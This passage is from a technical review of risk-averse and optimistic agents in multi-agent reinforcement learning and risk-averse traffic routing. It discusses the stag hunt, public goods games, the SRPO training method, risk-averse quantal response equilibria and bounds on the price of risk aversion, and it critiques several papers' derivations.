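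When one partner began to act arbitrarily, the cautious pairs kept most of their return and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. Gonzales and colleagues present this as the benefit of caution, but they measure each pair against its own undisturbed return. A pair that earns 60 would have to lose more than two-thirds of its return to end up below a pair that earns 20.

Risk-averse agents did better in the other test, the cooking game Overcooked, in which two agents share a small kitchen. With their usual partners, they did about as well as the other agents. When a partner acted arbitrarily 30 per cent of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their return, while the risk-neutral and least risk-averse agents kept less than 40 per cent. This may be because Overcooked has no equivalent of the hare, a safe reward for leaving the joint task. In some shared-effort games,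 risk aversion even raises contributions.

### Damping the updates instead of the payoffs

Ganguly and colleagues ask how two agents that already hunt stag can keep doing so while both are still learning. A learning agent has to try different actions, which makes it an unreliable partner, and near the threshold the resulting variation in payoffs makes it hard to tell whether stag or hare is better on average. If the partner hunts stag 75 per cent of the time, stag beats hare by only 0.5 on average, while the payoff from a single stag hunt has a standard deviation of about 4.3. An agent would need about 75 stag hunts for the standard error of its average payoff to fall to 0.5.

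In the meantime, a run of bad luck can convince an agent that its partner's probability of hunting stag is below the threshold. The agent then hunts stag less often, which gives the partner a reason to do the same. In a workshop version of the paper, Ganguly and colleagues call the beliefs above the threshold the "Basin of Trust" and those below it the "Basin of Fear".

Ganguly and colleagues argue that making the agents risk-averse about their payoffs weakens cooperation. They use entropic value at risk, a coherent measure at least as severe as CVaR, and approximate it as the mean minus β times the standard deviation. Hare always yields 2, so the penalty applies only to stag. The trust a hunter needs to choose stag therefore rises with β, and the region in which cooperation survives shrinks.

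The conclusion is correct, but its derivation is loose. With β = 0.9 and a partner who hunts stag 30 per cent of the time, the approximation gives stag a value of about −6.1, although a hunter's payoff cannot fall below −5. The formula for the new threshold also wrongly divides by the payoff spread of 10, which makes the predicted rise ten times too small. The exact CVaR threshold, 1 − 0.3α, supports the same conclusion without the approximation or the formula.

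Their own remedy leaves the agent's objective alone and changes how fast it learns. The agent keeps a running average p̂ of how often its partner hunts stag. After hunting stag itself, it multiplies its learning update by

1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂))

The factor is meant to make a single disappointment count for less when the partner is erratic. It is 1 when the partner is fully predictable. With β = 1 and a partner who hunts stag half the time, it is 0.8, so the agent learns a fifth less from each stag hunt. Updates after hunting hare keep their full size because the payoff from hare doesn't depend on the partner.

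Damping, however, weakens the agent's response to payoffs above its baseline, the average of its recent rewards, as well as to those below it. The condition that Ganguly and colleagues use in their proof implies that damping favours stag only if this baseline is above 2, the payoff from hare, so the method is better suited to preserving cooperation than to starting it. A pair that hunts stag successfully meets the condition, but if several failed hunts have brought a pair's average below 2, damping makes it harder for them to return to stag.

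To test the method, Ganguly and colleagues trained an agent for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. With extra noise in the partner's behaviour, the agent hunted stag more than 92 per cent of the time at β = 1, which damps the updates, and about 10 per cent of the time at β = −1, which amplifies them. With plain PPO, it hunted stag about 75 per cent of the time with the extra noise and 63 per cent without it.

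These figures are weak evidence about two agents that learn together, because the partner in the experiment did not learn but drew a new random mix of stag and hare at every step. If such a partner hunts stag half the time on average, then with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 an agent averages 0 from hunting stag and gets 2 from hunting hare. An agent that learned well from its own rewards should therefore choose hare, even though choosing stag would raise the joint payoff from 0.5 to 3.5.

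The paper also labels risk attitudes inconsistently. Its theory defines positive β as risk-averse, but the main experiment calls β = 1 "risk-seeking" and β = −1 "risk-averse". A second experiment, with several levels of partner noise, returns to the theory's labels. In that experiment, agents with β = 1 and β = 2 drop to about 50 per cent stag at the highest noise level, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stay above 90 per cent. So β = 1 is the most cooperative setting in one experiment and among the least cooperative in the other. The results would be compatible if the second experiment applied β to payoffs and the main one applied it to updates. The discussion of the second experiment suggests this, but the paper does not state it explicitly.

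Two of the three thresholds the paper predicts for damped learning are also wrong by its own formula, p* − βp*(1 − p*)/Δ, where p* is the risk-neutral threshold and Δ is the gap between the payoffs for joint and lone stag hunting. For the stag hunt at β = 1, the formula gives 0.70 − 0.21/10, or about 0.68, but the paper reports 0.58. For the game of Chicken, with payoffs of 4, 2 and −1, the formula gives 0.55, but the paper reports 0.45. Damping therefore lowers the predicted stag hunt threshold by only about 0.02, which seems too small to explain a rise in the stag rate from 75 to more than 92 per cent.

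### The case for optimism

Risk-seeking hunters might cooperate where cautious ones do not. By the same reasoning as before, a hunter that maximises the average over its best quarter of outcomes hunts stag whenever its trust is at least 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. At that level of trust, two such hunters will both hunt stag even though each initially expects the other to stay away, and each will then see that the other has come.

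*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), gives this idea a mathematical basis for teams that share a single reward. Earlier work often relied on rules of thumb to make agents optimistic, such as learning more slowly from bad results than from good ones. Zhang and colleagues instead give each situation an optimistic value, which is the highest expected return the team could reach by shifting its action probabilities, after subtracting a penalty for the size of the shift. This has the same form as a risk measure defined by the worst distribution, but it uses the best distribution instead. With a standard choice of penalty, it equals the entropic measure with its sign reversed.

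A proven formula gives the direction in which training should adjust the policies. It resembles the ordinary policy-gradient formula, except that it gives exponentially more weight to actions with better-than-expected results. It becomes the ordinary formula as the optimism parameter approaches zero.

They also prove that the deterministic policies where training can settle are exactly the deterministic equilibria, so optimism doesn't remove the poor equilibrium. Suppose the two stag hunters pool their payoffs and both reliably hunt hare. If one switches to stag, the pool still falls from 4 to −3, and optimism doesn't change this because the partner's action is certain. Optimism can only affect which equilibrium the agents reach, and only while their behaviour is still uncertain.

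Zhang and colleagues first tested this in a small grid world much like the stag hunt. Two agents each moved around a ring of four positions. They earned the most when both stood at position 2, but received a penalty of 10 if one moved to a neighbouring position. Standing together at position 4 earned them less but was safer. Risk-neutral training mostly led the agents to position 4, while optimistic training mostly led them to position 2. In this test, the algorithm computed all values exactly rather than learning them from noisy experience.

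The other test was less decisive. Two agents tilted a table to keep a ball at its centre, and the best optimistic setting scored an average of 169.2 over ten runs, compared with 167.9 for an older optimistic method and 167.1 for ordinary independent learning. Each gap is about one and a half standard errors, and the scores are averages, so they don't measure tail welfare.

Earlier work had also found limits to optimism. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents on the best quarter of their estimated returns. These agents found the highest joint reward in a toy game more often than risk-neutral agents did, but according to the paper, this advantage does not generally carry over to longer and more complex tasks. Ghaemi and colleagues describe DRIMA, a method that separates risk from teammates' behavior from risk in the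 environment. In the video game StarCraft, its agents outperformed other leading methods when they were optimistic about their teammates and risk-neutral about the environment. Zhang and colleagues likewise apply optimism only to the agents' choices of action and take plain averages over chance in the environment.

Optimism lowers an agent's payoff when the partner isn't optimistic too. If the partner actually hunts stag only 20 per cent of the time, the best-quarter hunter keeps hunting stag and averages −3, when hunting hare would yield 2. Ganguly and colleagues warn of a related problem, the "Optimist's Hangover", in which optimistic agents discover cooperation and then lose it because they overreact to noise in a partner's behaviour.

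### Changing the game

A designer can also reduce the loss from a failed hunt without changing the hunters' attitudes to risk, but this helps risk-neutral hunters much more than cautious ones. If hunting stag alone paid 1.9 instead of −5, a risk-neutral hunter would need a trust of only 0.03, but one with α = 0.25 would still need 0.76. However small the loss, it makes up the whole tail whenever the partner's chance of hunting hare is at least α.

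Hunters can avoid the loss entirely if they can call off a mismatched hunt. In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026), players prepare nets for rabbits or gear for stags, then inspect each other's equipment from a distance. A player who sees a mismatch can make a noise that scares off all the animals, and both players return to the preparation stage. When inspection is precise, players lose little by changing plans, and mistakes happen occasionally, every equilibrium ends in a joint stag hunt with probability close to one. The result depends on each player's power to veto the hunt, though it still holds if players can override a veto but lose enough by doing so.

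## Shared-effort games: cautious agents contribute more

In the stag hunt, a cautious agent protects itself by leaving the joint task. In other group tasks, leaving offers no protection because each agent depends on the result even if it contributes nothing. If two robots have to move a load, an idle robot is still worse off when the load stops short of its target.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study games of this kind, which economists know as public goods games. Player i's payoff is

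uᵢ = R(a₁, …, a_N) − cᵢ(aᵢ)

where a₁ to a_N are the players' actions, R is a reward that every player receives in full, and cᵢ is the cost of player i's own effort. They prove that caution about one's partners can raise the shared reward and even out the effort. Whether it also raises expected welfare or tail welfare depends on the game.

### Why players free-ride

In the main example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. Robot i pushes with force aᵢ, and its total reward is the shared reward, −½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)², minus ½aᵢ² for its own effort. A robot's best reply to a partner's force a is (1 − a)/2. If both robots reply this way, each pushes with a force of 1/3 and the object stops at 2/3.

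A planner would have each robot push with a force of 0.4. The joint payoff counts the reward twice, because both robots receive it. Each robot pushes too weakly because it supplies all the effort of pushing harder, while half the benefit goes to its partner.

These robots shirk equally, but in other games one player does most of the work while the other rests. Qu and colleagues measure free-riding as the gap δ between the two players' expected costs. This imbalance matters when partners change, because two agents that have each learned to rely on a hard-working partner will get little done together.

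### Strategic risk aversion

A strategically risk-averse agent is cautious only about what the other players will do. It values a strategy as if an adversary could alter its partner's behaviour but had to pay for the change:

value = min over p of { E[payoff if the partner plays p] + KL(p, y)/τ }

Here y is the partner's actual strategy and p is the altered one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when p equals y and grows as the two differ more. A larger τ reduces the penalty for deviations, so the agent prepares for worse ones. When τ is close to zero, the agent is risk-neutral.

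This is the entropic risk measure in its worst-distribution form. It penalizes changes to the probabilities, whereas CVaR limits them, so it has no tail share. Unlike CVaR, it doesn't scale in proportion to the stakes: at τ = 1, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.38, while an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth 0.57, well short of double. A designer who rescales an agent's rewards without adjusting τ therefore changes how cautious the agent is.

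Gonzales and colleagues show that a more general penalty covers both kinds of measure. A penalty of zero inside a fixed set of distributions and infinity outside it gives measures like CVaR. But this penalty jumps at the edge of the set, and many of the theorems require a smooth one, so results for entropic agents don't automatically hold for CVaR agents.

The agents in this model are not averse to their own randomness, because the game may have no equilibrium if players are averse to all randomness, including their own (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025, *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*).

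The model also assumes that agents choose imperfectly. Each agent receives a bonus of ε times the entropy of its strategy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. With this bonus, an agent takes better actions more often but does not always take the best one, a pattern called quantal response. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), no player can raise its risk-adjusted payoff plus this bonus by changing only its own strategy. As τ and ε approach zero, the RQE becomes a Nash equilibrium, the ordinary equilibrium of risk-neutral players.

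Caution has no effect here without some noise. The penalty for an action that the partner never takes is infinite, so an agent with a perfectly reliable partner has no risk to guard against.

### Two robots prepare for a weaker partner

The first theorem of Qu and colleagues covers games like the robots' task, in which the shared reward is a concave quadratic function of total effort and each player's cost is proportional to the square of its effort. Such a game has one RQE at which every player's risk-adjusted payoff is finite. At that equilibrium, the expected shared reward rises strictly with τ. This holds for any number of players, even when they differ in caution, noise and cost.

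For the two robots, each force follows a bell curve with variance ε/2 and mean 1/(3 − τε/2). With ε = 1, the equilibria are as follows:

| τ | Mean force of each robot | Partner's mean force that it prepares for | Loss per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| near 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.125 |

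The third column shows why cautious robots push harder. Their combined force falls short of the target on average, so the adversary does the most damage by weakening the partner further. At τ = 1, each robot pushes with a mean force of 0.4 but prepares for only 0.2 from its partner, and the best reply to 0.2 is 0.4.

The loss is smallest at τ = 1 because the robots' caution then exactly cancels their incentive to shirk, so they push as hard as the planner would want. Beyond that point they overwork. The shared reward keeps rising, but the cost of effort rises faster. Qu and colleagues' "free-lunch" theorem guarantees only a higher shared reward before subtracting the cost of effort.

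The losses in the table leave out a constant 0.75 per robot that comes from the noise itself, which is far larger than the 0.011 reduction from caution. Combining less noise with more caution lowers the total loss, since the mean force depends only on the product τε. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 100, each robot still pushes with a mean force of 0.4, but the noise adds only 0.0075 to the loss. The total is then 0.1075, slightly less than the 0.111 that two risk-neutral robots lose without any noise.

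Caution (τ) also has an upper limit in this model. At τ = 2/ε, the damage from shifting the partner's behaviour begins to outgrow the penalty, and every strategy looks infinitely bad. For N robots the limit is 2/((N − 1)ε), which is about 0.22 for ten robots with ε = 1.

Qu and colleagues don't examine tail welfare, but in this example it moves in step with expected welfare. If S is the total force and D is the difference between the two forces, the joint payoff is

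−0.2 − 1.25(S − 0.8)² − 0.25D²

The spread of S and D doesn't depend on τ, so caution changes only the mean of S, which is 0.667 at τ = 0, 0.8 at τ = 1 and 1 as τ approaches 2. The closer this mean is to 0.8, the less often the joint payoff falls below any given level. Tail welfare, like expected welfare, is therefore highest at τ = 1, and this holds for every tail share.

### When one worker is enough

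The second theorem bounds free-riding, measured as the gap between the players' expected costs of effort. It applies to two-player games with finitely many actions, where both players have the same cost function and the reward stays the same if they swap actions. Each such game has a constant C such that, for any δ > 0, the gap is at most δ in every RQE once τ exceeds C/δ².

The proof compares each player with an agent that considers only the worst possible partner:

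1. Because of the entropy bonus, each player takes every action with at least some minimum probability.
2. This puts an upper limit on the divergence between the partner's strategy and any other. At high τ the penalty is therefore small, and the player's objective is close to its payoff against the worst possible partner.
3. That worst-case payoff doesn't depend on what the partner really does, so in a symmetric game it is the same function for both players. With the entropy bonus, it has a single best strategy.
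4. Both players must be close to that strategy, and hence close to each other.

Qu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a game in which each player either works or rests. Both receive 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise, and working reduces a player's own payoff by 0.4. The noise parameter is 0.2. With risk-neutral players, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player works 88 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In the third, both work equally often. As τ rises, the two unequal equilibria move closer together and merge with the third.

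The theorem's bound is very loose here. C is about 12.3, so the theorem rules out the risk-neutral gap of 0.275 only when τ is above roughly 160, but the unequal equilibria vanish when τ is about 0.8.

Removing free-riding does not necessarily raise welfare. The joint payoff is 1.6 if one player works, 1.2 if both do and 0 if neither does, which gives these results:

| Equilibrium | Probability of working | Expected welfare | Tail welfare, α = 0.25 |
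|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, unequal | 0.88 and 0.20 | 1.38 | 0.75 |
| Risk-neutral, equal | 0.56 each | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| τ = 1 | 0.61 each | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| τ = 10 | 0.79 each | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| τ very large | 0.95 each | 1.23 | 1.19 |

The unequal equilibrium has the highest expected welfare, because one worker is enough and a second only adds effort. Players with τ = 1 share the work equally but have lower expected and tail welfare, because neither works reliably and both rest at the same time more often. At τ = 10, expected welfare is still 0.10 below the unequal equilibrium, but tail welfare is 0.25 higher. With very large τ, almost no work goes undone, and the cautious pair has higher tail welfare but lower expected welfare than the unequal equilibrium.

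Compared with the equal risk-neutral equilibrium, caution improves both measures at every level in the table. The effect of caution on welfare therefore depends on which equilibrium risk-neutral players would otherwise reach. In Qu and colleagues' cooking experiment, risk-neutral agents always ended up with unequal effort.

### Finding the equilibrium

No efficient general method is known for computing Nash equilibria, even in games with two players and finite lists of actions, and theorists have strong reasons to think none exists. Simple learning rules often lead instead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept in which the players' choices may depend on one another. Mazumdar and colleagues note that such an equilibrium can include actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

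Treating each imagined adversary as an extra player makes the problem easier, though it turns a two-player game into a four-player one. Each agent's payoff now depends directly on its own adversary, which has the opposite goal. The real partner affects that payoff only through the penalty that keeps the adversary close to the partner's behaviour. Each agent and its adversary therefore play something close to a zero-sum game, a type that is much easier to solve.

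Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, with enough noise and caution, any no-regret learning method finds an RQE of the original game when one averages the strategies over time. A no-regret method is one that in the long run does about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. For some choices of the penalty and the noise term, the condition is

ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1

where the subscripts refer to the two agents. The payoffs don't appear in it, so a designer can build agents that meet the condition before knowing what game they will play. More cautious agents can also meet it with less noise.

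Mazumdar and colleagues also fitted their model to people's average behaviour in 13 laboratory games and matched it to within 1 per cent, using parameters that satisfy the condition. This is weak evidence that people behave like RQE players, because two numbers describe average play in a game where each player has two actions, and the model has four parameters to fit them with.

*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) extends the approach to games that unfold over time. It widens the range of suitable parameters and gives a learning algorithm that provably converges to an RQE in two-player Markov games, whatever the payoffs. Each agent's choice depends only on the current state, not on the history of play. The algorithm updates the agents' policies faster than its estimates of each action's value, the reverse of common practice.

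An RQE can also be more stable than a Nash equilibrium when agents have to estimate their payoffs. Gonzales and colleagues consider two players who each receive 1 if both choose the first action, b if both choose the second, and 0 if they differ. A standard rule for selecting among the Nash equilibria switches from the first action to the second as b passes 1, so a tiny error in estimating b can change both players' actions. With enough regularisation from noise and caution, the RQE changes gradually. Its uniqueness also requires suitable parameters, although Gonzales and colleagues describe it as unique by construction. For example, the game with one necessary worker has three RQEs when τ is low.

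Qu and colleagues' guarantee for their own training method is narrower than Mazumdar and colleagues', because it depends on the payoffs. For two equally cautious agents with two actions each, its condition can hold only if ε is more than about twice the payoff range, whatever the value of τ. With that much noise, an agent takes its better action at most about 61 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the game with one necessary worker, where ε is a fifth of the payoff range, or the neural networks in their experiments. Training may still converge in these cases, but the evidence is experimental.

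### Training agents against imagined partners

The method, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), trains each agent with an adversary that stands in for its partner. The agent learns to do well with this adversary, which learns to reduce the agent's payoff but is penalized for deviating from the real partner's current policy. Earlier adversarial methods often lacked such a penalty and produced agents that were too conservative. SRPO takes about twice as long to train as the risk-neutral baseline, independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent runs ordinary PPO on its own rewards.

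The main test was a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked on a 5 × 5 grid. Both agents received a reward of 1 when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in the pot. Each lost 0.2 for every move it made and 2 for a collision. Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs with each method and then tested all combinations of agents.

In all 30 IPPO runs, one agent learned to avoid moving and let the other do the work. The free-riding agents did well with a partner that worked and badly with another free-rider. With SRPO at τ = 10, both agents worked. They scored higher than the IPPO agents even with their usual partners, and their scores barely changed with unfamiliar ones. Free-riding returned at low τ.

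Qu and colleagues also tried fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied pool of partners. They used 30 partners, taken from the early, middle and final stages of ten training runs. The resulting agent scored well below SRPO and also learned to free-ride, apparently because the partners were too alike.

The advantage with unfamiliar partners carried over to other tasks, but the gain with familiar ones did not always do so:

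- In Tag, two agents chase a runner. SRPO agents scored slightly lower than IPPO agents in training but lost much less when they faced a new partner or a new runner.
- In a simulated warehouse, the two methods did about equally well with the four robots they had trained with. When the number rose to ten, IPPO robots collided more often and SRPO robots delivered more goods.
- In the card game Hanabi, both methods did worse with unfamiliar partners, but SRPO's scores fell less.

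Making agents act more randomly did not produce the same benefit on its own. Raising the entropy bonus for IPPO agents had helped them play with unfamiliar partners in earlier work on Hanabi, but it did not make them reliable in Overcooked or Tag.

The last experiment used small language models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Two models answered a school mathematics problem separately, read each other's reasoning, and revised their answers over two more rounds. Qu and colleagues then paired models that had not trained together and counted how often both finished with the correct answer:

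| Model sizes (billions of parameters) | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.6% | 73.2% |

SRPO did better in every pairing. It also raised each model's own accuracy by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points when the partner was a small Llama model that had not been trained for the debate. When one model began with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, SRPO pairs more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong.

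These results are preliminary because Qu and colleagues trained each model only once with each method. Their confidence intervals cover variation between repeated evaluations but omit variation between training runs, which may matter a lot. With IPPO, for example, the largest model did much better with the smallest partner than with the 3-billion-parameter one. The debate also had no noise bonus and no stated private cost of effort, so neither theorem applies to it.

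These experiments report average returns or accuracy, and how much those averages change with the partner, but none measured tail welfare. An agent that does equally well with every partner has no especially bad pairing, which is valuable, but it may still do very badly in some episodes.

### Why fear of an idle partner raises effort

Caution helps in these games because the risk is that a partner stops working, and a player guards against that by working more. This is true of both the robots' task and the game with one necessary worker, since each player's effort can replace the other's. A free-rider is the most exposed to its partner's failure, so it has the most to gain from doing some of the work itself.

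A shared reward and a private cost are not enough to produce this effect. Suppose the game with one necessary worker is changed so that both players must work to earn the reward. Risk-neutral players each work about 94 per cent of the time. Extremely cautious players work only 12 per cent of the time, because they prepare for a partner who rests, and working alone would cost 0.4 and achieve nothing. Expected welfare falls from 1.00 to −0.07, and tail welfare at α = 0.25 falls from 0.41 to −0.34. The second theorem still holds because the players' efforts are equal, but both players have nearly stopped working, much as cautious hunters give up the stag in a stag hunt.

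Mazumdar and colleagues found a similar retreat when they computed equilibria for two agents crossing a grid beside a cliff. The agents' positions relative to each other affected how often their moves went astray. One agent stayed far from the edge and never reached its goal when it was more cautious and its choices were less noisy. When it was less cautious and its choices were noisier, it crossed successfully while the other agent waited for the path to clear.

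## Road traffic: cautious drivers and the argument for counting averages

The games so far had only a few players, and each player's main risk was what the others would do. In a road network with thousands of drivers, the main risk comes from chance events such as bad weather, roadworks or accidents. Cautious drivers who avoid an unreliable road crowd the reliable ones, which can lengthen the average journey. Researchers studying this problem measure the harm by total expected delay alone, and defend that choice with an argument about the long run.

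### Cautious drivers in a routing game

A routing game consists of a network of one-way roads with an origin and a destination. The model treats traffic as a continuous flow, so a single driver has no noticeable effect on anyone else. The expected delay on each road never falls as its traffic grows. An equilibrium in this model is a Wardrop equilibrium.

Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014), in *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*, add random noise to the delay on each road. Each driver then takes the route with the lowest value of

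mean delay + γ × variance of delay

where γ is zero for a risk-neutral driver and larger for a more cautious one. Variance is convenient here because the variances of independent delays add up along a route. CVaR does not add up in this way, but it can still define an equilibrium. In *Sample average approximation of CVaR-based Wardrop equilibrium in routing under uncertain costs* (2019), traffic is in equilibrium when every route in use has the lowest CVaR of delay, meaning the lowest average over its longest delays.

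The joint payoff in these games is the total delay with a minus sign. The price of risk aversion is the total expected delay when drivers are risk-averse, divided by the total expected delay when they are risk-neutral, in the worst possible network. Nikolova and Stier-Moses proved that it is at most

1 + γκη

- γ is the drivers' coefficient of risk aversion.
- κ is the highest ratio of variance to mean delay on any road at the risk-averse equilibrium. The product γκ is therefore the largest fraction that risk can add to a road's delay in a driver's calculation.
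- η depends on the layout of the network. It counts the forward stretches in a zigzag path that the proof constructs, and it is never more than half the number of junctions.

With two parallel roads, η is 1. Suppose an unreliable road takes 20 minutes on average, however many people use it, and drivers count its risk as another 10 minutes, so γκ is 0.5. A reliable road takes 30 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less otherwise. Risk-neutral drivers join the reliable road until it also takes 20 minutes, so everyone's journey averages 20 minutes. Cautious drivers all take the reliable road, so their journeys take 30 minutes, which is 1 + γκ times as long.

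The Braess network can be worse. It has two routes, each with a bottleneck and an unreliable road, in opposite orders. A reliable link road lets drivers go through both bottlenecks and avoid both unreliable roads. Suppose the unreliable roads are as before, the link takes 20 minutes, and each bottleneck adds nothing when half the traffic uses it but 10 minutes when all of it does. Risk-neutral drivers split evenly between the two routes and take 20 minutes. Cautious drivers all use the link and take 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 minutes. None gains by switching to an unreliable road, because that route also comes to 40 minutes once the driver counts the risk. Caution therefore doubles the average delay, which matches the value of 1 + 2γκ in this example.

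Nikolova and Stier-Moses show that the price of risk aversion is exactly 1 + 2γκ for Braess networks and 1 + γκ for series-parallel networks, whatever their size. A series-parallel network is one that can be built from a single road by repeatedly splitting a road into two consecutive roads or adding another road beside it. Such a network never contains a Braess network.

### How the proof works

The proof compares the two equilibria road by road:

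1. Label a road A if risk-neutral drivers use it at least as much as risk-averse drivers do, and B if they use it less.
2. Some path leads from the origin to the destination by following A roads forwards and B roads backwards. If such a path got stuck inside some part of the network, every road out of that part would carry more risk-averse than risk-neutral traffic, and no road into it would. More risk-averse drivers would then leave in total, which is impossible because the same number of drivers make the trip in both cases.
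3. No risk-averse driver can gain by changing route. It follows that their average delay is at most (1 + γκ) times the delay on the path's A roads, minus the delay on its B roads. By similar reasoning, the risk-neutral drivers' average delay is at least the delay on the A roads minus the delay on the B roads.
4. The A roads are at least as slow under risk-neutral traffic as under risk-averse traffic, and the B roads are no slower. The first inequality therefore still holds with the risk-neutral delays in it. Comparing the two inequalities shows that the averages differ by at most γκ times the delay on the A roads.
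5. The A roads form η separate stretches. Each stretch is part of a route that risk-neutral drivers use, so it takes no longer than their whole journey. The difference is therefore at most γκη times the risk-neutral average.

In a series-parallel network the path can consist of A roads alone, which makes η equal to 1.

At first it was an open question whether large networks could be as bad as the bound allows. Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2015), in *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing*, nested Braess networks inside one another to build networks that reach the bound whenever the number of junctions is a power of two. Kleer and Schäfer (2016), in *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games*, showed that the bound can be reached for every number of junctions. They also found that if drivers have many different origins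 and destinations, the ratio can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

These extreme networks require delays that rise steeply with traffic. If delays rise linearly, Lianeas and colleagues show that the ratio is at most 4/3 × (1 + γκ) in any network. A later paper, Cheng and Jiang's *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (2026), gives a much lower limit for mildly cautious drivers. The result covers drivers who accept any route that is at most a fraction ε slower than the fastest. Cautious drivers fit this with ε = γκ, because they take a slower route only when the extra risk on the faster one offsets the time it saves. Drivers who minimise CVaR also fit if no route's CVaR exceeds its mean by more than the fraction ε.

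With straight-line delays and a small ε, Cheng and Jiang's limit allows the total delay to rise or fall by a fraction of up to about √ε. For ε = 0.01 this is about 10 per cent in a network of any size, whereas the bound of Nikolova and Stier-Moses allows 50 per cent in a network with 100 junctions.

### When caution shortens the average journey

In both examples above, congestion slowed the reliable roads. Caution has the opposite effect if congestion slows the unreliable road instead. Suppose the unreliable road takes 20 minutes when everyone uses it and proportionally less when fewer drivers do, while a reliable road always takes 20. Risk-neutral drivers all use the unreliable road and take 20 minutes. If drivers count its risk as another 10 minutes, half of them switch. The unreliable road then takes 10 minutes, and the average journey takes 15.

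Kleer and Schäfer point out that a toll and a driver's allowance for risk have the same mathematical form, and that charging drivers for the delay they impose on others minimizes total travel time. In this example, the 10-minute allowance for risk equals that charge, so caution has the same effect as the toll.

Something similar happened when a language model chose how to commute. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) simulated 50 commuters who could take a direct subway or transfer to a mini-bus with 25 places. The subway always took 45 minutes. The mini-bus route took 30 minutes for those who got on the first bus and 52 minutes for those who had to wait for the next. One language model represented the whole group. On each simulated day it read a description of recent journeys and named the options to use more, and a fixed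 rule then adjusted the share of commuters using each option.

About 56 per cent of the commuters ended up choosing the transfer. The same share of CVaR-minimising commuters would choose it if α were about 0.16, and 52 per cent would at the more usual α = 0.05. Risk-neutral commuters would all choose the transfer, because it would take only 41 minutes on average even if everyone took it. At 56 per cent, the average across both options is about 38 minutes. Since the bus always has 25 places, the total travel time is the same every day, so caution improves expected welfare and tail welfare equally.

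In a second setting, the next bus came sooner, so the late journey took 45 minutes, the same as the subway, and 91 per cent chose the transfer. This is consistent with CVaR at the same α, but CVaR hardly predicts it. Once 59 per cent take the transfer, its CVaR is 45 minutes and the commuters are indifferent, so any share from 59 to 100 per cent is an equilibrium. Total travel time is the same in all these equilibria, since 25 people take 30 minutes and the other 25 take 45.

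Sun and Li also ran four settings in which the gap between a lucky and an unlucky bus journey grew from 10 to 22 minutes. With α at 0.16, CVaR predicts a share of about 53 per cent in all four. The model's shares were 52, 62, 53 and 52 per cent, with the second nine points above the prediction. In an earlier experiment on bus and subway choice, people's bus shares also rose and then fell as the bus became less predictable, from 44 to 51, 44 and 34 per cent. These results are not strong evidence that language models minimise CVaR, because one fitted number can reproduce one share and the model had instructions to reason like a person with limited rationality.

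### Accidents that delay one driver and accidents that delay everyone

None of the price-of-risk-aversion results measure the tail of the total delay. An example with two uncongested roads shows what this omits. The risky road takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 60 minutes with probability 0.1, so its mean is 24 minutes and its CVaR at α = 0.25 is (0.1 × 60 + 0.15 × 20) / 0.25 = 36 minutes. The safe road always takes 30 minutes. Risk-neutral drivers therefore take the risky road, while drivers who minimize CVaR take the safe one.

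Suppose there are 1,000 drivers. If accidents strike them independently, about 100 of them lose time on any given day, and the total hardly varies. If a single accident delays all of them or none, the total is either 20,000 or 60,000 minutes. Per driver, the two measures come out as follows:

| | Mean delay | Worst quarter of days |
|---|---|---|
| Risky road, independent accidents | 24 | 24.5 |
| Risky road, one shared accident | 24 | 36 |
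| Safe road | 30 | 30 |

The drivers' caution makes both measures worse when accidents are independent. If the accident is shared, their caution makes the average 6 minutes worse but the tail 6 minutes better. An individual driver can't distinguish the two cases, because each driver's own risk is the same in both.

Most real risks lie in between. If the drivers form equal groups and accidents strike each group independently, the safe road has the better tail with up to six groups. With seven, the risky road averages 29.8 minutes over its worst quarter of days, and the safe road is worse on both measures. A planner therefore needs to know how much the players' losses coincide. This may depend on the players' own choices, as when banks create shared shocks.

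### The case for counting expected totals

Nikolova and Stier-Moses argue that a planner can ignore the tail because a planner cares about the long term, and over time good and bad days average out by the law of large numbers. The same goes for emissions, which depend on total traffic over many years.

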